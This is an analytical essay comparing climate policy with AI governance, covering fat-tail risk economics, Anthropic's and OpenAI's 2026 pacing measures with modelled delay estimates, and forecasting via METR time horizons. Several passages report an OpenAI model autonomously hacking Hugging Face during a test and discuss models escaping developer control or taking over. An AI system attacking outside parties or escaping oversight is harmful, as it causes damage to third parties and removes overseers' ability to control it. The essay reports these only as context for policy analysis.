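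Both sides thought that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. The *AI 2027* side adds that other controls will probably fail once AI is much more capable than people. Both sides think it would be dangerous if AI rapidly improved itself in secret inside a company.

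Some of the shared forecasts were too cautious. The group did not expect AI to discover new science independently by early 2029, but Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The statement also said that AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter acknowledged mounting evidence that agents could do so on certain kinds of tasks. These errors concern capability, so they do not refute the claim about diffusion. But they weaken the case for expecting strong AGI to be far away, which is where the two sides differ most.

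Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis more than their thesis. In 2025 they barely discussed AI that automates AI research, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong if such automation succeeded. A year later they were founding a research organisation, partly to measure that automation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for "dramatic institutional change". They still think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They plan to test regularly, as models improve, whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

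## The case that climate lessons hold at any speed

Some climate policy experts think that AI's speed changes the deadline but not the lessons. They argue that governments and campaigners should do for AI what worked for the climate, avoid what failed, and start sooner. People can follow some of this advice at once, because it only involves thinking or speaking differently. The rest depends on the kind of organisations and public support that took decades to build for climate policy.

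### A small chance of a very large loss

*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013) uses a model of two possible futures to work out how much it is worth paying to avoid a climate disaster that probably won't happen. In the likely future, people consume the expected amount, set at 1. In the other, which has a small probability *p*, a catastrophe leaves them only a fraction *b* of that. Cutting emissions today raises consumption by the same small percentage in both.

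That percentage is worth more to people who have lost nearly everything. Under a common assumption about how people value extra money (a relative risk aversion of 2), a 1% gain matters ten times as much to someone living on a tenth of the expected amount. The value of cutting emissions is then proportional to

(1 − *p*) + *p* / *b*

With no risk of catastrophe, this equals 1. The table shows how it changes for increasingly severe disasters, depending on how fast their probability falls.

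| Consumption left (*b*) | Probability, falling slowly | Value of cutting emissions | Probability, falling fast | Value of cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.09 | 1% | 1.09 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.50 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 4.33 | 0.0001% | 1.00 |

If the probability of a disaster falls fast as its severity rises, an analyst can safely ignore the worst cases. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail, and a disaster with a one in 300 chance makes emissions cuts more than four times as valuable. When the calculation includes ever more severe disasters, that value becomes infinite. Weitzman calls this result absurd, since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. He treats it as a warning that a study of only the likely outcomes may leave out the most important part of the calculation.

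The date of a loss still matters, because Weitzman's full formula includes a discount factor that gives less weight to later losses. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss a century away counts for about 5% of the same loss today, and one ten years away for 74%. The argument is therefore stronger when the danger is closer.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman briefly mentioned AI, listing "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen disasters that might be as bad as the worst climate change. He thought climate change more worrying than the others, but noted that it develops slowly enough to leave some chance of learning and changing course. A fast AI disaster would leave less chance to do so.

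A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, applies Weitzman's reasoning to AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids". The author, who studies the energy transition, doesn't know how likely an AI catastrophe is but thinks even a small chance justifies rules. Because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years, the author wants work on them to begin immediately and hopes policymakers will treat Claude Mythos as a warning shot.

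The probabilities are much harder to estimate for AI. In 2009 Weitzman could average 22 published studies to get a rough 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7 °C. For AI, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. Weitzman also asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. He left that question open, and he didn't settle how to weigh the small chance of catastrophe from climate change against similar risks from remedies such as nuclear power.

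Jones avoids infinite values by using the figure of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of the country's output per head. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of which spending could remove. He then varies the time left before the danger arrives:

| Years until the risk | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Share of the avoidable risk removed |
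|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 44% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 76% |

With less time, people should spend more each year, but they will still remove less of the risk. Speed therefore changes more than the deadline in this model, because a society that follows the lesson perfectly ends up less safe if it has five years than if it has twenty.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A legislator can't learn from the fat-tail argument which measures would work.

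### Newman's long game

In 2023, Steve Newman, who has also written at length about clean energy, argued for patience in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, and ChatGPT had alarmed many people who had never thought about AI. Newman told them that they would be dealing with the danger for years, however urgent it seemed, and that panic was a poor strategy. He said they should build the organisations and relationships that would let governments act once solutions existed.

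Newman's main example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, which he expected to cost from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion or more. He credits its size to decades of work on public opinion. Many of its well-designed details came from organisations that had spent years developing policy and earning the trust of politicians and their staff. Some of the policies were recent, but the organisations were much older. He concludes that people worried about AI can start building such groups before they agree on what to ask for.

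Technology had to improve as well. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when Newman wrote, and he doubts that voters in 1975 would have accepted the clean-energy rules that voters accept now. He expects AI rules to depend on technical progress too. For instance, a government can require companies to watermark AI-generated content only once someone has invented a watermark that works.

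Chatham House's study of past crises supports part of this case. It reports that crises seldom produce new machinery for governing and more often put existing machinery to use. In 2016, countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, with the help of a draft that had been ready for years. Chatham House also warns that attempts to build expert bodies and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail.

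This supports starting early, but it doesn't show that there is time to be patient. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for AI developers, in September 2025, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* compares that interval with the forecast of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI is one or two years away, and questions why stricter laws would take less than a year if a mild one took three.

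Newman assumed that the most serious risks lay in the medium and long term, and that society could more or less handle the disruption of the next few years. People who took his advice in 2023 have had three years to build what he recommended, but someone who starts now and believes Amodei's forecast needs a different plan.

### Cliffs and crises

Campaigners have also learned from their mistakes. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate campaigns, describes how the target of limiting warming to 1.5 °C came to seem like the point at which all was lost. The target was useful because it gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but climate scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost and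 that every fraction of a degree still mattered.

The author sees the same habit in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and doubts that AI will turn from safe to dangerous overnight. He suggests looking instead for preparations that make sense in every scenario. Newman had made a similar point when he called the temperature targets "rallying cries", but Newman allowed one exception for AI, the point at which a system could escape human control. If that point exists, the danger would increase suddenly there, and nobody knows where it is. The lesson is therefore sound for job losses or online fraud, which get worse gradually, and much less certain for the danger that worries Bengio and colleagues most.

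Presenting a false point of no return does more harm when change is fast. Just over nine years passed between the Paris Agreement and the end of 2024, while a forecast that places decisive AI two or three years ahead can prove wrong within one parliamentary term. Campaigners who had based their whole case on that date would then lose credibility, even if the danger was only slightly delayed.

The essay is equally doubtful that a big enough crisis will force governments to act. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the floods in Pakistan in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 did not produce change in proportion to the problem. The essay's explanation comes from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones, all at the same time. For many years climate politics had the disasters and the ideas but no strong movement.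 That began to change with school strikes, campaigns against investment in fossil fuels, and a lawsuit by elderly Swiss women.

AI has already had one possible warning shot, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which an autonomous AI system hacked a company that hosts AI models. Some commentators expressed shock or asked whether the crisis was big enough to produce robust regulation. Others answered that the hack was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage moved on. A writer in Resources hopes that Mythos will serve as a warning shot, but the earlier incident is a reason for doubt.

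Chatham House is more optimistic about what crises can achieve. It says that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone, and points to the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the stricter bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. These crises may have led to rules because everyone could see which reactor and which banks had failed, whereas no single company or country causes a flood. An AI disaster traced to one developer's model might be closer to Chernobyl. Even then, Chatham House expects good rules only if people have prepared them beforehand, so it agrees with the campaigner that a crisis isn't enough.

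According to the essay, AI policy has plenty of ideas but lacks a movement. Building one may require campaigning on different subjects. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people worried about job losses and only 27% about AI that turns against human intentions, the lowest share for any concern. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, the call to action that drew the loudest applause was about AI's effects on children. Climate campaigners spent years presenting graphs and frightening forecasts before they found that everyday concerns persuaded more people. The essay also describes the long neglect of adaptation as regrettable.

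### Schwab and the climate worker

Josephine Schwab, who leads an AI safety governance research team at Arcadia Impact, thinks the people who govern AI have ignored most of this experience. In *Governing the Unprecedented* she argues that climate policy went wrong partly because governments waited until the harm was visible, and that "slow recognition is as dangerous as slow response". She contrasts this with the response to ozone damage. Once scientists had accepted the evidence, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987 within two years.

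Schwab calls uncertainty about the next generation of AI models perhaps the strongest case for precaution, because governments may have only years to act. Many people treat the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. Schwab's position resembles Weitzman's, though she offers no way to decide how much precaution is enough.

A reader who works on climate replied to the forum post *What AI governance can learn from climate*, accepting many of the parallels but finding few "actionable implications" in them. To this reader, the parallels seemed mainly to show how hard it is to act wisely when a problem is uncertain and politically divisive and many parties have to cooperate. On this view, climate history should make people more pessimistic about AI but doesn't help them decide what to do differently.

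Schwab conceded that her article was more diagnosis than advice, but gave three recommendations. Governments should give capability thresholds legal force, much as Bengio and colleagues propose. An international agreement should penalize withdrawal, for example by restricting market access. Campaigners should work through existing political channels, since climate groups and others have spent decades earning trust and access to parliaments.

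These instructions are usable, so the objection doesn't fully hold. But Schwab models the first two on the Montreal Protocol, which had measurable indicators and trade measures against countries that stayed out. The climate agreement she mentions, Paris, is her example of failure, because countries could leave it without penalty. The climate worker was largely right about climate policy itself, which offers more warnings than designs to copy. The article in Resources gives another reason for doubt. Many good climate policies, including carbon prices, have gone unused at the federal level in the United States for years, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle there.

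### Which lessons need time

People don't need years to start taking unlikely disasters seriously, stop treating one date as a point of no return, or discuss jobs as well as extinction. A company can also adopt a capability threshold quickly. A legislature needs longer, and Schwab admits that rapid development makes good thresholds hard to set. Countries can't make an agreement hard to leave until there is one they want to join.

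Trust, public support and experienced organisations take the longest to build. AI groups can borrow some of them, as Schwab proposes. Chatham House similarly suggests that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a treaty. That would help in a market crash but would do little about a model that had escaped its developer's control. For dangers that no existing institution is suited to handle, the climate lesson is that building one should have started years ago.

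Newman wrote in 2023 that AI would probably move faster than climate change, so either safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow AI down.

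## The case that the pace of AI can be chosen

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for their own industry to slow down, which they called pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and slowing it when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. If this is possible, governments could narrow the gap between AI and the law by slowing AI as well as by legislating faster.

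The warming so far would persist even if emissions stopped tomorrow. Future emissions depend on the choices of billions of people and nearly every government, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that building AI carries fixed odds of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his view, the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how societies govern it.

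Employees of these companies are less sure that anyone can choose the pace. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

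### Anthropic's three steps

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced three measures that Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else. Each slows a different part of the work:

| Measure | What it slows | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research; sale of current models |
| Pause until misuse filters improve | General release of new frontier models | Training, and use inside the company |
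| Wait of 14 days after training | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | The same research with older models; safety work |

Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

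The release pause protects against criminals and other outsiders who might misuse a model. It does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company, as an OpenAI model did when it attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The 14-day wait is aimed at AI that helps build its own successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

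### Six weeks for two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its forecasting model to assess the November measures. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research did not stop. Pretraining is one of several ways to make AI more capable, and the others continue while pretraining is paused. At the rate of improvement in training methods that Bengio and colleagues reported, six weeks of research makes training about 11% more efficient, so a run that starts in January gets more out of the same chips than one that starts in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*,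 calls this an algorithmic overhang and therefore prefers rules that restrict the use of a new model rather than its training.

By contrast, if the whole world emitted no carbon dioxide for six weeks and then carried on as before, total emissions and the warming they cause would reach every later level six weeks later than without the pause.

Waiting periods do better in the same model, because they apply again to each new generation of AI. They still gain less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.)

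A larger delay would need limits on research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company that cuts this research from 64% of its computing power to about 20% raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. AI could therefore be used more widely while its capabilities improve more slowly.

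| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
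| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Very rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures are not independent, because the AI Futures Project produced most of them and Gould and Bostock used its model. They also assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. But Amodei shares that assumption, so the estimates are a fair test of his plan. Amodei (2026) wrote in the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

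Another critic, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), makes his case without a model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he likens the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself quickly, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

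Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland is measuring how much everyone gains from it. A country that cuts its emissions alone is in a similar position to Anthropic, because it bears the full cost and gets a small part of the benefit.

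A reader of the same post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its chips for the next stage of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The public can't yet check whether a pause is real, which is the best argument for the audited logs that Larsen and Dean propose.

### What OpenAI paused

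OpenAI had already slowed part of its work in the summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on graded tasks, for the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on that date, while smaller runs continued. The statement does not mention any pause in pretraining, though news reports described the pause more broadly as one in frontier training.

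It gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Right after the incident, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. In August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

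OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers, so it may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (quoted by SmarterX). By early September, Anthropic had also disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

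These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop a large training run when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it will stop for long. In October, Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6 Astra on its own staff's work.

### Rivals and copies

If one company slows down, its rivals may not. A law could bind every American company, but Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A longer slowdown might only change which country builds the most dangerous systems first.

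*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and might also steal algorithms or weights. If American models were weaker, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The argument is persuasive as long as Chinese companies are behind, but it is weaker once they catch up, because copying would then explain less of their progress.

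In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the American lead in months understates it. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country can use that power to run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could speed up again after a pause. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for instance if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if export controls broke down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to tighten those controls and backs three bills on chips for that purpose.

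Open-weight models limit what a release pause can do, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The best of them trail closed models by six or seven months on cybersecurity. Holding back a new closed model makes it harder to copy, since rivals can't distil a model they can't query. A pause could therefore gain somewhat more than six or seven months, but only if no open-weight developer matches the new model through its own research.

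Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but would not wait for it before carrying out the rest of the plan.

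### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if each could do so alone. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, days after the companies' leaders had endorsed pacing. The subscribers alleged that these public endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

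Some proposals only work if companies agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits on pretraining that no developer would cross until people understood AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover like the idea but think developers could cheat. For example, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, and it would score badly on ordinary text.

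Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because if Congress set the same waiting period for everyone, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement. But the slowdown would then have to wait for Congress, and slow legislation was one of the reasons for wanting a slowdown.

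### What the time is for

Amodei thinks the pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense then because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so extra time would be more useful now.

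The pace of AI may matter less than how companies use their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Among the tested rules that also cut capabilities research, the best did at most one percentage point better. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the benefit comes from safety research, so we can learn little from the result about what a legislature could do with a delay.

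Larsen and Dean do want governments to use it. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and say governments should use that time to work towards a more durable system of control. So far Amodei credits the White House with a hotline to China for reporting incidents and an accord that supports outside evaluators inside AI companies. At the end of November he was still only outlining what a federal law might contain.

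The climate record gives little reason to think that governments will use extra time well, and even California's mild AI law took almost three times as long as the delay that Larsen and Dean hope to gain. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is about fourteen years away, and governments took longer than that to get from the first climate treaty to the Paris Agreement.

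## How well warming and AI progress have been predicted

How useful extra time would be depends partly on how well people can predict what is coming. Climate scientists have predicted the pace of warming well for half a century. AI researchers can extrapolate from a fairly steady record of past progress, but the two best-known readings of that record lead to forecasts that differ tenfold after only two years.

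### Seventeen old forecasts of warming

Scientists have published computer projections of global warming since about 1970, so the early ones can be checked against what happened. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017. Ten agreed with the measured warming, within the margin of error.

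A warming projection can miss because the model gets the physics wrong and responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers misjudged how much people would emit, which depends on economics and politics. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much each model warmed for a given change in radiative forcing. Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet's energy balance before the temperature responds.

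Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 0.5 watts per square metre and projected 0.25 °C of warming. If forcing actually rose by 0.4 and the planet warmed by 0.20 °C, the projection was a quarter too high. But the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 °C per watt per square metre in both cases, so the physics was right and only the assumed emissions were wrong. When compared by this ratio, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

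The best-known inaccurate forecast of warming came from the NASA scientist James Hansen, whose main scenario in 1988 had the planet warming about 50% faster than it did. The scenario assumed too much methane and too many of the ozone-destroying gases that countries were about to restrict under the Montreal Protocol. With the actual forcing, Hansen's model produces warming close to what was observed.

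The second test is somewhat easier to pass because nobody knows exactly how much forcing has changed, which widens the range of acceptable answers. The uncertainty comes mainly from pollution particles, whose effect is hard to measure. The forecasts are still impressive, because global temperature had hardly risen between 1940 and 1970 and extending that trend would have given a forecast of little or no warming. The early modellers forecast warming because they relied on physics instead of the recent trend.

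### From tonnes to degrees

The rule that links total past emissions of carbon dioxide to temperature is simple enough to use without a computer:

warming = *k* × cumulative emissions

The IPCC's 2021 assessment puts *k* at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range (at least a two in three chance) of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A decade of emissions at today's rate comes to 420 billion tonnes, which adds 0.19 °C, or between 0.11 and 0.26 °C across the likely range of *k*.

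The actual rate of 0.27 °C per decade is higher because the rule covers only carbon dioxide.

Warming rises with total carbon dioxide emissions in a straighter line than one might expect. Each extra tonne traps less heat than the one before, because the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths the gas absorbs best. On its own, this would make the line flatten. But as emissions add up, oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of them, and the deep ocean takes up heat less readily. These effects roughly cancel the first, though they may not at much higher levels of warming.

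The rule still lets a government calculate how much warming a policy would prevent before adopting it. A country that avoids a billion tonnes of emissions prevents about 0.00045 °C of warming, regardless of the decade in which it avoids them.

### What the heat of 2023 and 2024 left open

The largest long-standing uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. In 1979, a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a best estimate of 3 °C. Four decades of research halved the width of the range but barely moved its middle. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns clouds, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat.

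In a 2024 comment in *Nature*, *Climate models can't explain 2023's huge heat anomaly*, Gavin Schmidt of NASA wrote that 2023 had been up to 0.2 °C warmer than climate scientists expected. Schmidt had helped to check the 17 old projections and did not distrust climate models in general. 2024 was hotter still.

In *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo* (2025), Goessling, Rackow and Jung traced much of the gap to a loss of low clouds, which left the planet reflecting less sunlight than at any time in the satellite record. They could not determine how much of the loss was due to chance, cleaner air, or warming itself. Chance variation will reverse, and cleaner air causes a one-off rise in temperature, but if warming removes low clouds, climate sensitivity is probably at the high end of the range. Hansen and colleagues argued in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*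 (2025) that sensitivity is about 4.5 °C, above the IPCC's likely range.

Scientists also disagree about whether warming has sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested temperature records up to 2023 and found no detectable surge. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that their method could have detected one only if the rate of warming had risen by more than half. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, first removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, which cause much of this variation. They then found a clear acceleration, from just under 0.2 °C per decade between 1970 and 2015 to about 0.35 °C per decade since.

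The two results are compatible because a real change can be too small for the first method to detect. The second result depends on how accurately the natural effects were estimated before they were removed. Forster and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.27 °C per decade, which falls between the two rates, and their likely range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C includes both.

Competing estimates of the current rate of warming differ by a factor of less than two. Over the next two years, that would mean warming of 0.04 °C at the lower rate or 0.07 °C at the higher one.

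### How METR puts a number on AI progress

AI progress has no measure equivalent to temperature, but one well-known chart tracks it by plotting each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The chart comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention a suggestion that this chart could do for AI risk what the Keeling Curve did for the climate. The Keeling Curve is the record of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, begun in 1958, that first clearly showed the gas's steady rise.

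METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks against the clock. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task in human time, *t*:

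log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *α* reflects the agent's ability and *β* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when the right-hand side is zero, so its 50% time horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though many misread it as how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of what an employee does in five hours, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. An employee who knows a project well would finish many of them sooner, so METR compares the times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

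### Seven months or less than four

METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

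Part of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, although neither model had changed.

In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), this time using much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the doubling time in this update is about 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

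The difference between seven months and 3.6 sounds modest, but it compounds:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A one-week horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 11 weeks |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 64 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | About two years |

In the first case, AI agents in late 2028 would have an even chance of completing a software project that takes a skilled person about three months. In the last case, they would have the same chance of completing one that takes that person two years. The gap between the forecasts widens with time, from about ninefold after two years to nearly ninetyfold after four. By contrast, the ratio between forecasts of steady warming at 0.2 and 0.35 °C per decade stays the same.

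The rate of growth matters much more than the exact horizon of any one model, and it is also the more robust estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

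Even a reliable estimate of past growth doesn't establish how growth will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to METR's January data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve matched its data much better than a straight line did. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where such a curve would level off.

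### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

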